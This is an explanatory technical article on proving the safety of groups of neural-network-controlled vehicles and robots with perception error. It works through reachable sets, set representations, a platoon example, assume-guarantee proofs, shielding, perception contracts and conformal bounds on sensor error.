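# Reachability verification for swarms of learned controllers with imperfect perception

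## A group of learned controllers and what has to be proved about it

Reachability verification proves that a machine under automatic control stays out of dangerous states. An analyst models the machine, specifies its possible starting states and the errors and disturbances it may face, and computes a set containing every state it can then reach. If that set contains no dangerous states, the model can never enter one. The method was developed for single machines with hand-written control rules. It is harder to apply when neural networks control the machines, their sensors make errors, and several machines react to one another.

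An agent is a vehicle, robot or other unit with its own state (such as its position and speed) and its own controller. A swarm is a group of two or more agents whose motions depend on one another. A learned controller is a neural network that maps what an agent perceives to a command, such as an acceleration. Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023), in *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, give the usual reasons for using one. A network can imitate a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step, with less computation, and it can carry out policies from reinforcement learning. But networks are highly sensitive to small changes in their inputs, and in a swarm the effect of a small change at one network spreads to the others.

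Simulation alone does not show whether such a system is safe. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan ran 5,000 random simulations of a small system with four modes of operation, and only six entered one particular mode. They also report more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive search found quite easily.

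### The closed loop

Time advances in steps, and a prime marks a value one step later. For agent i, with j running over the other agents that affect it, one step has four parts:

yᵢ = sᵢ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + eᵢ  (perception)

uᵢ = πᵢ(yᵢ, mⱼ)  (command)

mᵢ′ = μᵢ(yᵢ)  (message)

xᵢ′ = fᵢ(xᵢ, uᵢ, xⱼ, uⱼ, wᵢ)  (motion)

The true state is xᵢ. The function sᵢ gives what perfect sensors would report, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, and eᵢ is the perception error, so yᵢ is the perceived state. The network πᵢ turns the perceived state and any messages mⱼ from other agents into the command uᵢ. The function μᵢ composes the message that agent i sends. Each message takes one step to arrive, so messages in transit are part of the group's state. The function fᵢ describes the dynamics, and wᵢ is a disturbance such as wind. The dynamics, perception and controller together form the closed loop, in which each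 output affects later inputs.

The controller acts on the perceived state yᵢ, while the vehicle's motion depends on the true state xᵢ. If a vehicle is 10 m behind another but measures 10.2 m, the 0.2 m error affects its motion only through the controller's command. A model that used xᵢ in both places would assume perfect sensors, and one that used yᵢ in both would make the vehicle's position jump whenever its sensor erred.

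For a single agent, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, assume that each measurement error lies within known limits, but assume nothing about its distribution. They then bound the network's output over the range of true values widened by those limits. Earlier work often left out measurement error. Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, gave the network the full true state to keep the presentation simple, and noted that adding a function between the environment and the network would remove this restriction.

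Coupling is the dependence of one agent's next state on the state or messages of another. In the equations above it can enter through the physics, through the sensors or through the messages. Gates and colleagues classify control architectures by whose states each controller reads:

- in centralised control, every agent's command depends on the states of all agents;
- in distributed control, it depends on the states of some of the other agents, the neighbours;
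- in decentralised control, it depends on the agent's own state only.

Agents under decentralised control can still depend on one another. In Gates and colleagues' equations, agent i's next state is the sum of its current state, its neighbours' states and its command, each multiplied by a fixed matrix, plus a known outside input. The neighbours' states therefore affect agent i even if its controller ignores them.

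### What a reachable set can prove

The reachable set at step k, written Rₖ, contains every state the closed loop can be in at that step, from any allowed start and under any allowed error. R₀ is the set of initial states, and Rₖ₊₁ contains every state the loop can reach in one step from a state in Rₖ. For a swarm, each of these states lists the states of all agents at once.

The horizon is the number of steps over which the claim has to hold. Chen and Sankaranarayanan give several reasons for keeping it finite: failures often show up within a known time if they occur at all, a model with uncertain parameters may stop being valid later, and the problem without a time limit is often harder. A proof for a horizon of 50 steps does not cover any step after the 50th.

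Computing Rₖ exactly is rarely possible. Everett and colleagues call it computationally intractable for their loops, and *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports the same for nonlinear systems under neural control. Analysts therefore compute an over-approximation R̂ₖ, a set that contains Rₖ and may be larger.

Let U be the unsafe set, for example all states in which two vehicles overlap. If R̂ₖ and U share no states, then Rₖ and U share none either, because every state in Rₖ also lies in R̂ₖ. If this holds at every step up to the horizon, the model is safe over that period. If R̂ₖ and U do overlap, the check is inconclusive, because the system may be able to reach the shared states or the approximation may have added them.

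Chen and Sankaranarayanan show both outcomes for an automatic insulin pump. They computed the blood glucose levels a patient could reach over 24 hours under two versions of the control algorithm. For one version, the computed set stayed below 260 mg/dl, which proves that bound for the model. For the other, the analysis could not prove the bound. This does not show that the second version violates it, because, as Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out, methods of this kind cannot produce a concrete counterexample, a run that starts in an allowed state and ends in an unsafe one.

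A method is sound if its claim of safety is never false when its assumptions hold. Those assumptions include the model of the physics and the limits on the errors, so a sound method can wrongly claim safety if a camera errs by more than the analyst allowed. A bound is conservative if it is larger than what it bounds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A method that declared every state reachable would be sound but too conservative to prove any system safe. Most work in the field tries to compute sets that are sound and still small enough not to overlap U.

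A conservative analysis can make a working controller appear to fail. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, studied a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They divided the range of positions and speeds into rectangular cells, bounded the network's output on each cell, and computed which cells the car could enter next. Near one point on the slope, the engine is barely strong enough to overcome gravity. Large cells there would make the computed sets show the car stuck on the hillside, although the real controller gets it to the top. Julian and Kochenderfer split such cells until the error disappeared and ended with 341,523 cells for a system with only two state variables. A swarm has many more variables, and the number of cells grows very quickly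 with each one.

The same question can also be answered backward, by starting from U and finding the states that lead into it. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), forward sets suit a check from one given set of starting states, while an agent can use backward sets to determine in general which states guarantee safety. For a fixed controller, the set of states that lead into U in one step is called a backprojection set.

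### Boxes, polytopes and zonotopes

A computer needs a finite description of each set. It also has to move the set through the dynamics, enlarge it by the possible errors and compare it with U. No common shape makes all three operations both efficient and exact.

A box, or interval bound, gives each variable a separate lower and upper limit. It is easy to check against a speed limit or a minimum distance, but it cannot express a relation between variables. For example, if two gaps in a line of vehicles always add up to 20 m, a box still includes states in which both gaps are at their shortest.

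A polytope is a bounded set that satisfies a finite list of linear inequalities. Because an inequality may involve several variables, a polytope can represent the constraint that the two gaps add up to 20 m. Intersecting two polytopes only requires joining their lists, but the computation needed to enlarge one by a set of errors grows exponentially with the number of variables, according to *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021).

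A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors G₁ to Gₚ. It contains every point c + α₁G₁ + … + αₚGₚ in which each α lies between −1 and 1. A linear map acts on the centre and on each vector separately, and adding another zonotope of errors appends its vectors to the list, so both operations are exact and take little computation. But the list grows with every step, and programs that shorten it enlarge the set. The intersection of two zonotopes is in general not a zonotope.

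A small calculation shows how much the shape can matter. Take a square with sides of length 1 and a system that turns it by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the turned square has sides of length √2. If each step starts from the previous box, the sides grow by a factor of √2 every time and measure 16 after eight steps, although the true square has only made one full turn back to its starting position. A zonotope represents the turned square exactly at every step. Althoff and colleagues discuss this build-up of error, which is usually called the wrapping effect. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) warns of the same danger in neural loops, where a sequence of one-step boxes may become coarse even though each box is guaranteed to enclose the true set.

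All three shapes are convex, meaning they contain the straight line between any two of their points. Reachable sets of nonlinear systems are generally not convex, so even the tightest convex shape around them includes some surplus. Splitting the initial set into pieces reduces the surplus but requires more computation.

### From hybrid systems to swarms

Reachability analysis came out of computer science. In the early 1980s researchers began to check automatically whether digital systems with finitely many states meet their requirements. In the 1990s they extended this work to hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes, as a thermostat does. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995), in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, proved that reachability is undecidable even for automata with simple clocks and a single stopwatch, which means no algorithm can answer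 the question in every case. Over-approximation became the practical alternative, and the first tools that could handle nontrivial continuous dynamics appeared in the early 2000s. In their later survey, Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that set-based methods can handle linear systems with more than a billion state variables, but only tens of variables when the dynamics are nonlinear and hybrid.

Neural controllers appeared in this literature around 2018. Akintunde and colleagues, who knew of no earlier method that gave guarantees for a neural agent in a closed loop with its environment, translated both agent and environment into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* describes other early methods that combined the network with a model of its surroundings and passed the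 result to existing reachability tools, often with large over-approximation errors. By 2021, Everett and colleagues had reported bounds with a fifth of the conservatism of the previous best method, in 1/150 of the computing time. They replaced that method's semidefinite programs with simpler linear ones and used part of the time saved to split the initial set.

Work on groups followed in 2023, when Gates and colleagues published what was, to their knowledge, the first method aimed explicitly at several agents with neural controllers. Their controllers read exact states, and the uncertainty they studied was in the model of the physics (1 percent in their vehicle example). Research on imperfect perception has mostly developed separately. Chen and Sankaranarayanan listed cameras and laser scanners among the persistent challenges, because a proof has to link the state of the system to the images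 its sensors might produce. As late as November 2025, *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced what its authors believe to be the first framework for perception-based systems built on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, an older technique that obtains reachable sets from a partial differential equation. The technique handles nonlinear dynamics well, but the computation it requires rises sharply with the number of state variables, which makes it hard to apply to groups. A proof for a swarm with imperfect perception has to handle the coupling between agents and the perception error together.

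### A line of vehicles

A line of vehicles is small enough to work through by hand. Vehicle 0, the leader, drives at a constant speed of v metres per step. Vehicles 1, 2, 3 and so on follow, each aiming to stay d metres behind the one in front. If pᵢ is the position of vehicle i, its gap error is

gᵢ = pᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ − d.

A positive value means that the vehicle has fallen too far back, and a negative value means that it is too close. Gates and colleagues use the same quantity for their line of vehicles, but their state also includes each vehicle's speed and acceleration. Here vehicles change speed instantly, so the gap error is the whole state.

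Follower i perceives gᵢ + eᵢ, where the perception error eᵢ can take any value between −0.2 and 0.2 m and may change at every step. It adds the correction

uᵢ = 0.5(gᵢ + eᵢ)

to the common speed v. In a real vehicle a network would compute the correction from camera images. The linear rule takes its place here as a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in that normally comes with a bound on how far it can differ from the network; the example sets that difference to zero.

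The equations of motion follow from the positions. In one step the leader advances by v and follower i by v + uᵢ. For the first follower, the new gap error is (p₀ + v) − (p₁ + v + u₁) − d. The common speed cancels, which leaves

g₁′ = g₁ − u₁.

Every later follower has a vehicle in front that makes corrections too, so one more term survives:

gᵢ′ = gᵢ + uᵢ₋₁ − uᵢ  for i = 2, 3, and so on.

This is decentralised control under the definitions of Gates and colleagues, since each correction depends only on the follower's own gap error. If positions were the states, the same controller would use the states of two vehicles and count as distributed. The coupling is the same either way and comes from the term uᵢ₋₁.

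All gap errors start at zero, so the initial set is a single point. Safety means that every gap error stays between −1 and 1 m, with d large enough that vehicles within this band cannot touch. An analysis that returned a range of −0.9 to 0.9 m for every follower at every step would prove the line safe over its horizon, but a range of −1.1 to 1.1 m would not show whether the line is safe.

The term uᵢ₋₁ has an effect from the first step. Suppose that follower 1 perceives a gap error of 0.2 m where there is none, while follower 2 perceives its own gap correctly. Follower 1 speeds up by 0.1 m per step and ends the step 0.1 m too close to the leader. Follower 2 applies no correction, so its gap error goes from zero to 0.1 m.

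## Why a proof for one agent does not cover the group

A safety proof for a single agent always rests on some limit to what its surroundings may do. Let zₖ stand for everything that reaches agent i from outside at step k, such as the positions of nearby objects, incoming messages and wind, and let W be the set of values the analyst allows. The guarantee then has this form:

if zₖ lies in W at every step before K, then agent i is safe at every step up to K.

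*Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) models each action of a neural agent as leading to any of a finite number of next states, and checks every branch for a limited number of steps. It also proves that without this limit, no algorithm can decide in general whether the agent and its environment must eventually reach a given condition, even if each action has only one possible outcome.

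An analyst can show that zₖ stays in W without studying agent i if the surroundings consist of walls, parked vehicles and bounded wind. But if they include another learned agent, zₖ depends on the output of that agent's network, whose inputs depend on the state of agent i. Whether zₖ stays in W then depends partly on what agent i does, so a proof that assumes zₖ stays in W cannot establish it.

### Two vehicles in a corridor

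A corridor has two lanes of cells. At every step, a vehicle advances one cell. If something is within three cells ahead in its lane, the vehicle switches lanes as it advances. Otherwise it stays in its lane.

This rule gets the vehicle past any single fixed obstacle. If the obstacle is in the vehicle's lane, the vehicle changes lanes before reaching it, finds the other lane empty and has no reason to return. If the obstacle is in the other lane, the vehicle never changes lanes. The proof is complete and needs no time limit, but its W contains only cases in which the other object does not move.

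Now suppose that two such vehicles meet head-on in lane 1, three cells apart.

| Step | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cell 0, lane 1 | cell 3, lane 1 |
| 1 | cell 1, lane 2 | cell 2, lane 2 |
| 2 | cell 2, lane 1 | cell 1, lane 1 |

Each vehicle sees the other in its lane and moves over, so they are in the same lane again, one cell apart. Both move over once more and collide on the way, when their paths cross at the same point at the same moment. A check that only compared positions at the end of each step would miss this collision, because the vehicles are never in the same cell at those times. If the vehicles instead start an even number of cells apart, they also collide, because they end up in the same cell.

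The vehicles collide because each reacts to the other in the same way at the same time. No test with a fixed obstacle would reveal a fault in either vehicle. Vehicle A would even get past B safely if B drove towards it from cell 3 and kept its lane.

Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024), in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, found that two agents could collide even though their networks imitated a collision-avoidance rule with a small average error. They trained both networks on a million examples to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, an established rule for avoiding collisions between moving agents. The mean squared difference between the networks' commands and the rule's fell to 0.001. Allowing for position errors as large as an agent's radius, they found relative positions from which the pair could collide at the next step, particularly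 where the routes to the two goals cross. In simulations, the agents did collide from some starting positions in which they were not touching.

### The second follower in the line

The same gap appears in the line of vehicles, without any dramatic manoeuvre. For the first follower, substituting the correction u₁ = 0.5(g₁ + e₁) into g₁′ = g₁ − u₁ gives

g₁′ = 0.5g₁ − 0.5e₁.

If g₁ lies between −0.2 and 0.2 m, the first term is at most 0.1 m in size. The second is also at most 0.1 m, because the perception error never exceeds 0.2 m. The new gap error is therefore within 0.2 m. Since the gap error starts at zero, it stays within 0.2 m at every step. No smaller bound holds for all time, because a constant perception error of −0.2 m produces gap errors of 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 m and so on, approaching 0.2 m.

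This proof has a premise that is easy to overlook, namely that the vehicle ahead drives at constant speed. The leader does. The second follower has the same controller and the same sensor limits, but its equation also contains follower 1's correction:

g₂′ = 0.5g₂ − 0.5e₂ + u₁.

Suppose follower 1 overestimates its gap error by 0.2 m for two steps while follower 2 underestimates its gap error by 0.2 m. In the first step u₁ is 0.1 m, which leaves g₁ at −0.1 m and g₂ at 0.2 m. In the second step u₁ is 0.05 m, and g₂ becomes 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25 m. Both sensors stayed within their limits and both controllers followed their rule, yet the bound copied from follower 1 does not hold for follower 2. The vehicles are still well inside the safe band of 1 m, but errors can grow larger in a longer line.

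### What happens when agents are added

Drones whose policies were trained alone can collide often when they race together. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) simulated races with one to eight four-rotor drones, all flying copies of the same learned policy. They tested four policies from each training method, each in 64 races from varied starting positions. The policies trained alone had no input about other drones, so all the copies followed the same racing line. With four drones on the track, the probability of a collision at the first gate was 85 percent.

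Policies trained together can still fail with different partners. When four policies learned together and could observe one another, they settled on complementary racing lines and avoided nearly all collisions. But when Geles and colleagues raced each policy against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60 percent of the race on average. The policies had learned to be safe around particular partners, so their safety again depended on their surroundings. A change of partners can also invalidate error rates measured beforehand. Slides for *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems*, a US National Science Foundation project, describe situations outside the training distribution as more likely and more severe in groups of learned agents.

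The most robust policies, which trained against earlier versions of themselves and a fixed pool of other opponents, completed about 90 percent of the race in simulation with four drones, the number used in training, and 56 percent with eight. On a real track, a policy of this type finished all 13 solo runs and every race with two or three drones. With four drones, it completed an average of 91 percent over only three races. The real drones received their positions from a motion-capture system, so these failures occurred even though the drones did not have to locate opponents with an onboard camera, which is much harder.

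Much larger groups show a similar decline. *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* (2025) describes simulations of a controller based on a graph neural network in an area with a fixed width of 8 m. The safety rate was nearly 100 percent with up to 512 agents and close to 80 percent with 1,024, but only about half of the 1,024 agents reached their goals safely. Because the area stayed the same size, density rose with the number of agents, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The same is true of *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026), which tested policies trained with three agents in larger groups on a map of fixed size. The comparison methods became unsafe, while the paper's method, which explicitly constrains the agents' motion, remained safe.

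Part of any such increase in collisions comes from the number of pairs. Three agents form 3 pairs and ten agents form 45, which is 15 times as many. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average number of overlapping pairs per step also rose about 15-fold between these group sizes, while the rate per pair stayed between 0.0011 and 0.0019, so each pair was roughly as safe as before. But a claim that no two agents ever collide is harder to satisfy with 45 pairs than with 3, because a single collision makes it false.

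### Choosing the condition

An analyst could try to repair a single-agent proof by changing W. Suppose that the proof for follower 2 allows the vehicle ahead to depart from the common speed by up to c metres per step. If g₂ is within b metres of zero, the next gap error is within 0.5b + 0.1 + c, and this is no larger than b if

b = 0.2 + 2c.

With c = 0, the bound is 0.2 m, but follower 1 violates the condition as soon as it makes a correction. If the analyst knows nothing about the network ahead and allows any speed change the vehicle can physically make, say 1 m per step, the bound is 2.2 m, which is far outside the safe band, so the check is inconclusive. Proving safety requires c to be at most 0.4 m and a reason to believe that follower 1 stays within that limit.

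In the corridor, a large W rules out every controller. If B may take either lane at each step, it can match A's choice twice in a row, and no controller that keeps A moving forward will prevent a collision.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, encountered this difficulty with a line of ten cars. They wanted to give each of the nine controlled cars a shield, a filter that lets the controller choose only actions from which the car can remain safe. Each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. But if the car behind can do anything, it may cause a crash that leaves both cars damaged and at a standstill. A damaged car can no longer control its distance from the car in front, so no shield exists for any controlled car except the rearmost, which has nothing behind it.

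*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) reports the same outcome in three of six benchmark tasks. In one of them, a runner must pass through doors that stay open only while other agents stand on pressure plates, and must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If the other agents may step off their plates at any time, the runner cannot safely enter a doorway.

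Even where agents can behave cautiously, caution can keep them from reaching their goals. In *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (2026), a safety layer prevented every collision in the reported tests, but the success rate fell from 88 to 68 percent as the number of agents rose. Agents at the front filled the space around the goals, and those behind waited outside until their time ran out.

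Another option is to analyse all agents together, so that W only has to describe what lies outside the group. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) takes this approach, treating several neural agents with memory and their uncertain environment as one system. The difficulty is the size of the joint state space. When Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute one shield for just three cars, they stopped after 12 hours with less than 3 percent of the work done.

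### Proofs that rely on one another

In assume-guarantee reasoning, each agent has its own proof, which assumes certain limits on the behaviour of the other agents. The other agents' proofs must guarantee those limits. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) traces the method to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, who introduced it for checking systems built from components.

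In the line of vehicles, follower 1 has a gap error of at most 0.2 m and a perception error of at most 0.2 m, so its correction is at most 0.5(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2 m per step. The proof for follower 2 can use this limit as an assumption. With c = 0.2, the formula above bounds follower 2's gap error by 0.6 m, which is inside the safe band. The argument is not circular, because the proof for follower 1 uses no assumptions about follower 2.

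Brorholt and colleagues require such an order, so they number the agents and let each one rely only on the guarantees of lower-numbered agents. In their line of cars, the numbering starts at the back, and each car assumes that the car behind will not hit it, which that car's shield guarantees. With this assumption, a shield exists for every controlled car. To compare computing times, they cut the largest permitted distance in the three-car problem from 200 m to 50 m. A single joint shield then took 78 minutes to compute, and the separate shields took 3 seconds. The analyst still has to supply the guarantees, and Brorholt and colleagues call finding them an art.

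Many groups have no such order because the agents react to each other, and a careless argument can then reach a false conclusion. A collision between the two vehicles in the corridor always involves both, so the statement "if B never collides, A never collides" is true, and so is the reverse. Together, these statements do not prove that neither vehicle collides, because they are also true when both vehicles crash, as they do here.

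Induction over time removes the circularity. Let Gᵢ(k) mean that agent i meets its guarantee at step k. The argument is valid under three conditions:

- Gᵢ(0) holds for every agent;
- if all agents have met their guarantees up to step k, then Gᵢ(k+1) holds for every agent i, whatever the allowed errors and disturbances;
- the guarantees together rule out every unsafe state, including any collision between steps.

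The guarantees at step 0 then imply those at step 1, which imply those at step 2, and so on. No agent's guarantee depends on another guarantee for the same step. Adding this delay to the false argument about the corridor changes the claim to "if neither vehicle has collided by step 1, neither collides on the way to step 2", which the table above shows is false. A guarantee that A keeps its lane whenever it meets an oncoming vehicle does work, because B can then move over once and the two pass safely.

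Adalat and colleagues apply this principle to agents with finitely many states and actions. In their smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Only the joint choice (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team gains most from (1, 0). If each agent must be safe whatever the other chooses, both must choose 0, which rules out the best outcome. If agent 2 guarantees that it will choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1. Brorholt and colleagues use a system with the same structure to show the opposite mistake, in which each agent permits 1 because it is safe for some choice by the other. Both may then choose 1, which is unsafe.

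To certify a set of guarantees, Adalat and colleagues start with all joint states of the agents and their environment. They delete every state in which an agent has already broken its guarantee. They also delete every state where they cannot give each agent a list of permitted actions such that every combination of choices leads to a remaining state, and they repeat this until nothing changes. The guarantees are valid if the starting state remains and if together they imply the group's safety requirement. In the largest tasks, they searched up to 12,001 candidate sets and certified at most 390. This method lets agents rely on one another without being placed in an order, but certification still runs over the joint states, so the work grows with the number of those states.

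Neither method accounts for sensor error. Brorholt and colleagues let each agent see only some of the variables, but it sees those exactly. Adalat and colleagues require that each agent can determine its permitted actions from what it observes. In the line of vehicles, the guarantee that follower 1 gives follower 2 depends on follower 1's perception error. If that error could reach 0.3 m instead of 0.2 m, follower 1's corrections could approach 0.3 m per step, and the assumption in follower 2's proof would fail even though follower 2 had not changed.

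## Bounding the perception error of each agent

The proofs for the line of vehicles assume that no follower misjudges its gap error by more than 0.2 m. For a real follower, an analyst has to establish this limit for the camera and the neural network that processes its images.

### Why the limit applies to the estimate and not to the image

A formal specification of a neural network that processes camera images would have to state the correct output for every possible image. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, calculates that there are about 10^362,000 possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size. A bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to define a lane marking in terms of pixel values, because its appearance changes with the light, the road surface and the colour of the paint.

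Many verification tools for neural networks avoid this problem by checking that small changes to a given image cause only small changes in the output, which does not show that the original output was right. Limits on individual pixels are also poorly suited to physical changes. A slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel, so limits wide enough to allow for it would be too loose to prove anything (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025, *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*).

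Hsieh instead treats the camera and the network as one component that takes the true state and outputs an estimated position. The input and output each have only a few variables, and the correct output is the true position. The image no longer appears in the equation yᵢ = sᵢ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + eᵢ, and the analyst only has to bound eᵢ.

### One limit for every state

The simplest bound is a single number η that the error never exceeds in any state. *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) computes such a number from the network itself. The method starts from a limit on how far noise or an attack can alter the image, then bounds each neuron's output, layer by layer, to obtain a range that contains every estimate the network could produce. η is the largest distance from the true state to any point in this range.

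The last step enlarges the reachable set by the effect of the error. For follower 1 in the line of vehicles, this gives

X′ = 0.5X ⊕ [−0.1, 0.1],

where X contains the possible gap errors at one step and X′ those at the next. The symbol ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. The interval is the effect of the perception error on the gap. Starting from zero, this gives the same bound of 0.2 m as the earlier calculation by hand.

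This proof covers every sequence of errors up to η. But Wang and colleagues assume that the network makes no error on an undisturbed image, so their η measures only the effect of the disturbance. They call bounding the network's own inaccuracy very challenging in general. Their method also works near only one observed image at a time. Computing a bound for all images is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time, and existing methods handle only small, simple networks.

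The bounds can be loose even near individual images. Wang and colleagues tested a small network that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even. Its output ranged from −0.09 to 1.19, and the largest error bounds over 100 images were −0.25 and 0.29. They demonstrated the control step on a separate example because the method was not yet efficient enough to run both steps together.

### A limit that depends on the state

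A single number has to cover the state in which the network performs worst. A perception contract lets the limit vary with the true state x:

|e| ≤ η(x).

Suppose that a follower's camera measures small gap errors more accurately than large ones, so that its measurement of a gap error g is off by at most 0.1 + 0.1|g| m. Within the safe band of 1 m this is at most 0.2 m, so the uniform limit is also correct. But under the contract, if the gap error is within b metres of zero, the next is within 0.5b + 0.5(0.1 + 0.1b) metres, which is no larger than b if b is at least about 0.11 m. Follower 1's gap error therefore stays within 0.11 m of zero, compared with 0.2 m under the uniform limit. The limit on its corrections, which disturb follower 2, also falls from 0.2 to 0.11 m per step.

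Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, build contracts by computing how large the error can be before it endangers the system. They divide the states into cells and, in each cell, fit a linear function to the network's estimates on sampled images, which captures any systematic bias. They centre a ball of permitted estimates on the function's value and use an optimisation program to make it as large as possible without including any estimate that would lead the controller to violate a chosen condition at the next step. A software checker then confirms that the controller code and the model of the motion preserve the condition for all permitted estimates. Hsieh and colleagues do not prove that the real network's estimates fall inside the balls, but they count how many do on a separate set of images.

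Their main test used a simulated electric car that steers by lane markings. The condition required that the tracking error, which combines distance from the lane centre with heading, never increase. With the finest division, into 160 cells, more than 90 percent of estimates fell inside the ball in several cells, but the share was low in a band of cells through the lane centre. A car on course has almost no tracking error, so even a slight misjudgement increases it, and the permitted ball shrinks to almost nothing. Hsieh and colleagues consider the low share harmless when the car is centred and aligned. Elsewhere in the band, they attribute the low share to the condition, which the car cannot always meet within one step. A simulated farm robot driving between rows of crops showed the same pattern.

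Hsieh and colleagues sampled evenly from the positions, headings, road types and lighting conditions in the simulator. These may occur in very different proportions in real traffic, so a share of 90 percent does not mean that the car is safe 90 percent of the time.

### A model of how the image changes

An analyst who knows exactly how the image changes with the state can bound the images directly. Estornell and colleagues do this for networks that turn images into commands without an intermediate estimate. Each object in the scene has a mask, which marks its pixels, and a geometric transformation that depends on the state. One of their test systems, Acrobot, has two linked arms. The first arm rotates about a fixed point, and the second moves with the end of the first while rotating by its own angle. If the first angle is between 45 and 50 degrees and the second is between 10 and 13, these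 ranges determine the set of possible images of the arms.

The reachable set for one time step then takes four calculations:

1. For each object, an existing method called DeepG gives every pixel a lower and an upper limit, both linear functions of the rotation and shift.
2. The objects are layered over the background, with those in front covering those behind. CROWN, a method that encloses nonlinear operations between linear bounds, combines the limits for the separate objects into limits for the whole image.
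3. CROWN carries these limits through the controller network and returns a range of commands.
4. The equations of motion turn the ranges of states and commands into a box of possible next states, which is the starting point for the next step.

Earlier methods of this kind applied one transformation to the whole image. According to Estornell and colleagues, they could not produce a sound set for even one step of Acrobot or CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. The new method produced useful sets for several steps on 100-by-100-pixel images. Bounding the images took 26 seconds for Acrobot and 17 seconds for CartPole, compared with about 5 seconds each at 25 by 25 pixels.

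The sets became looser over time, especially for Acrobot's second arm, and tended to be looser at higher image resolutions. Larger images may be harder to bound, but Estornell and colleagues trained a separate controller for each image size, so differences in the controllers' behavior may also explain the looser sets.

The proof holds for every image the model can produce. It requires a scene made of separable objects and a known link between state and image, so Estornell and colleagues consider the method best suited to simulation. Learned camera models can generate more realistic scenes, but they may not be able to generate every real image.

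| Type of bound | What it needs | What it proves | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform worst case | A limit on the total error, including the network's own inaccuracy | Safety under every sequence of errors within the limit | The error is small and similar in all states |
| Perception contract | Estimates paired with true states across the operating range | Safety as long as the estimates obey the contract | The error varies strongly with the state |
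| Geometric image model | A mask and a transformation for every object | Safety for every image the model can produce | The scene has a few rigid objects and controlled lighting |

### Turning measured errors into a bound

The limits in a perception contract usually come from measurements. The largest error in a test is not a bound by itself, because the next one may be larger. Conformal prediction turns measured errors into a limit that holds with a stated probability, whatever the shape of their distribution. The common version, split calibration, keeps the data for training and for calibration separate:

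1. Train the perception network and then leave it unchanged.
2. Collect N new cases that played no part in the training, and record the size of the error in each.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an acceptable failure probability α, and take the error with rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With a probability of at least 1 − α, the error in a new case is no larger than the measured error of rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of measurements and the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. Suppose that nine measurements gave errors of 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20 m. For α = 0.2 the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the limit is 0.15 m. For α = 0.1 the rank is 9 and the limit is 0.20 m. For α = 0.05 the rank is 9.5, rounded up to 10, which exceeds the number of measurements. A finite limit at this level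 requires at least 19 measurements.

The formula relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten values, so it has an 80 percent chance of being among the lowest eight. Independent cases from the same source are exchangeable, but successive camera readings from one drive generally are not, because a patch of fog or a low sun affects many readings in a row.

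A limit that holds for one reading may not hold for every reading in a drive. If the reading at each of 50 steps had an independent 90 percent chance of staying within the limit, all 50 would do so with a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. The union bound applies even when the readings are dependent, because the probability of at least one failure is never greater than the sum of the individual failure probabilities. To keep that sum at 10 percent with an equal share for each step, each step may fail with a probability of only 0.2 percent. That requires at least 499 calibration cases for each step, and with exactly 499, the limit is the largest error measured.

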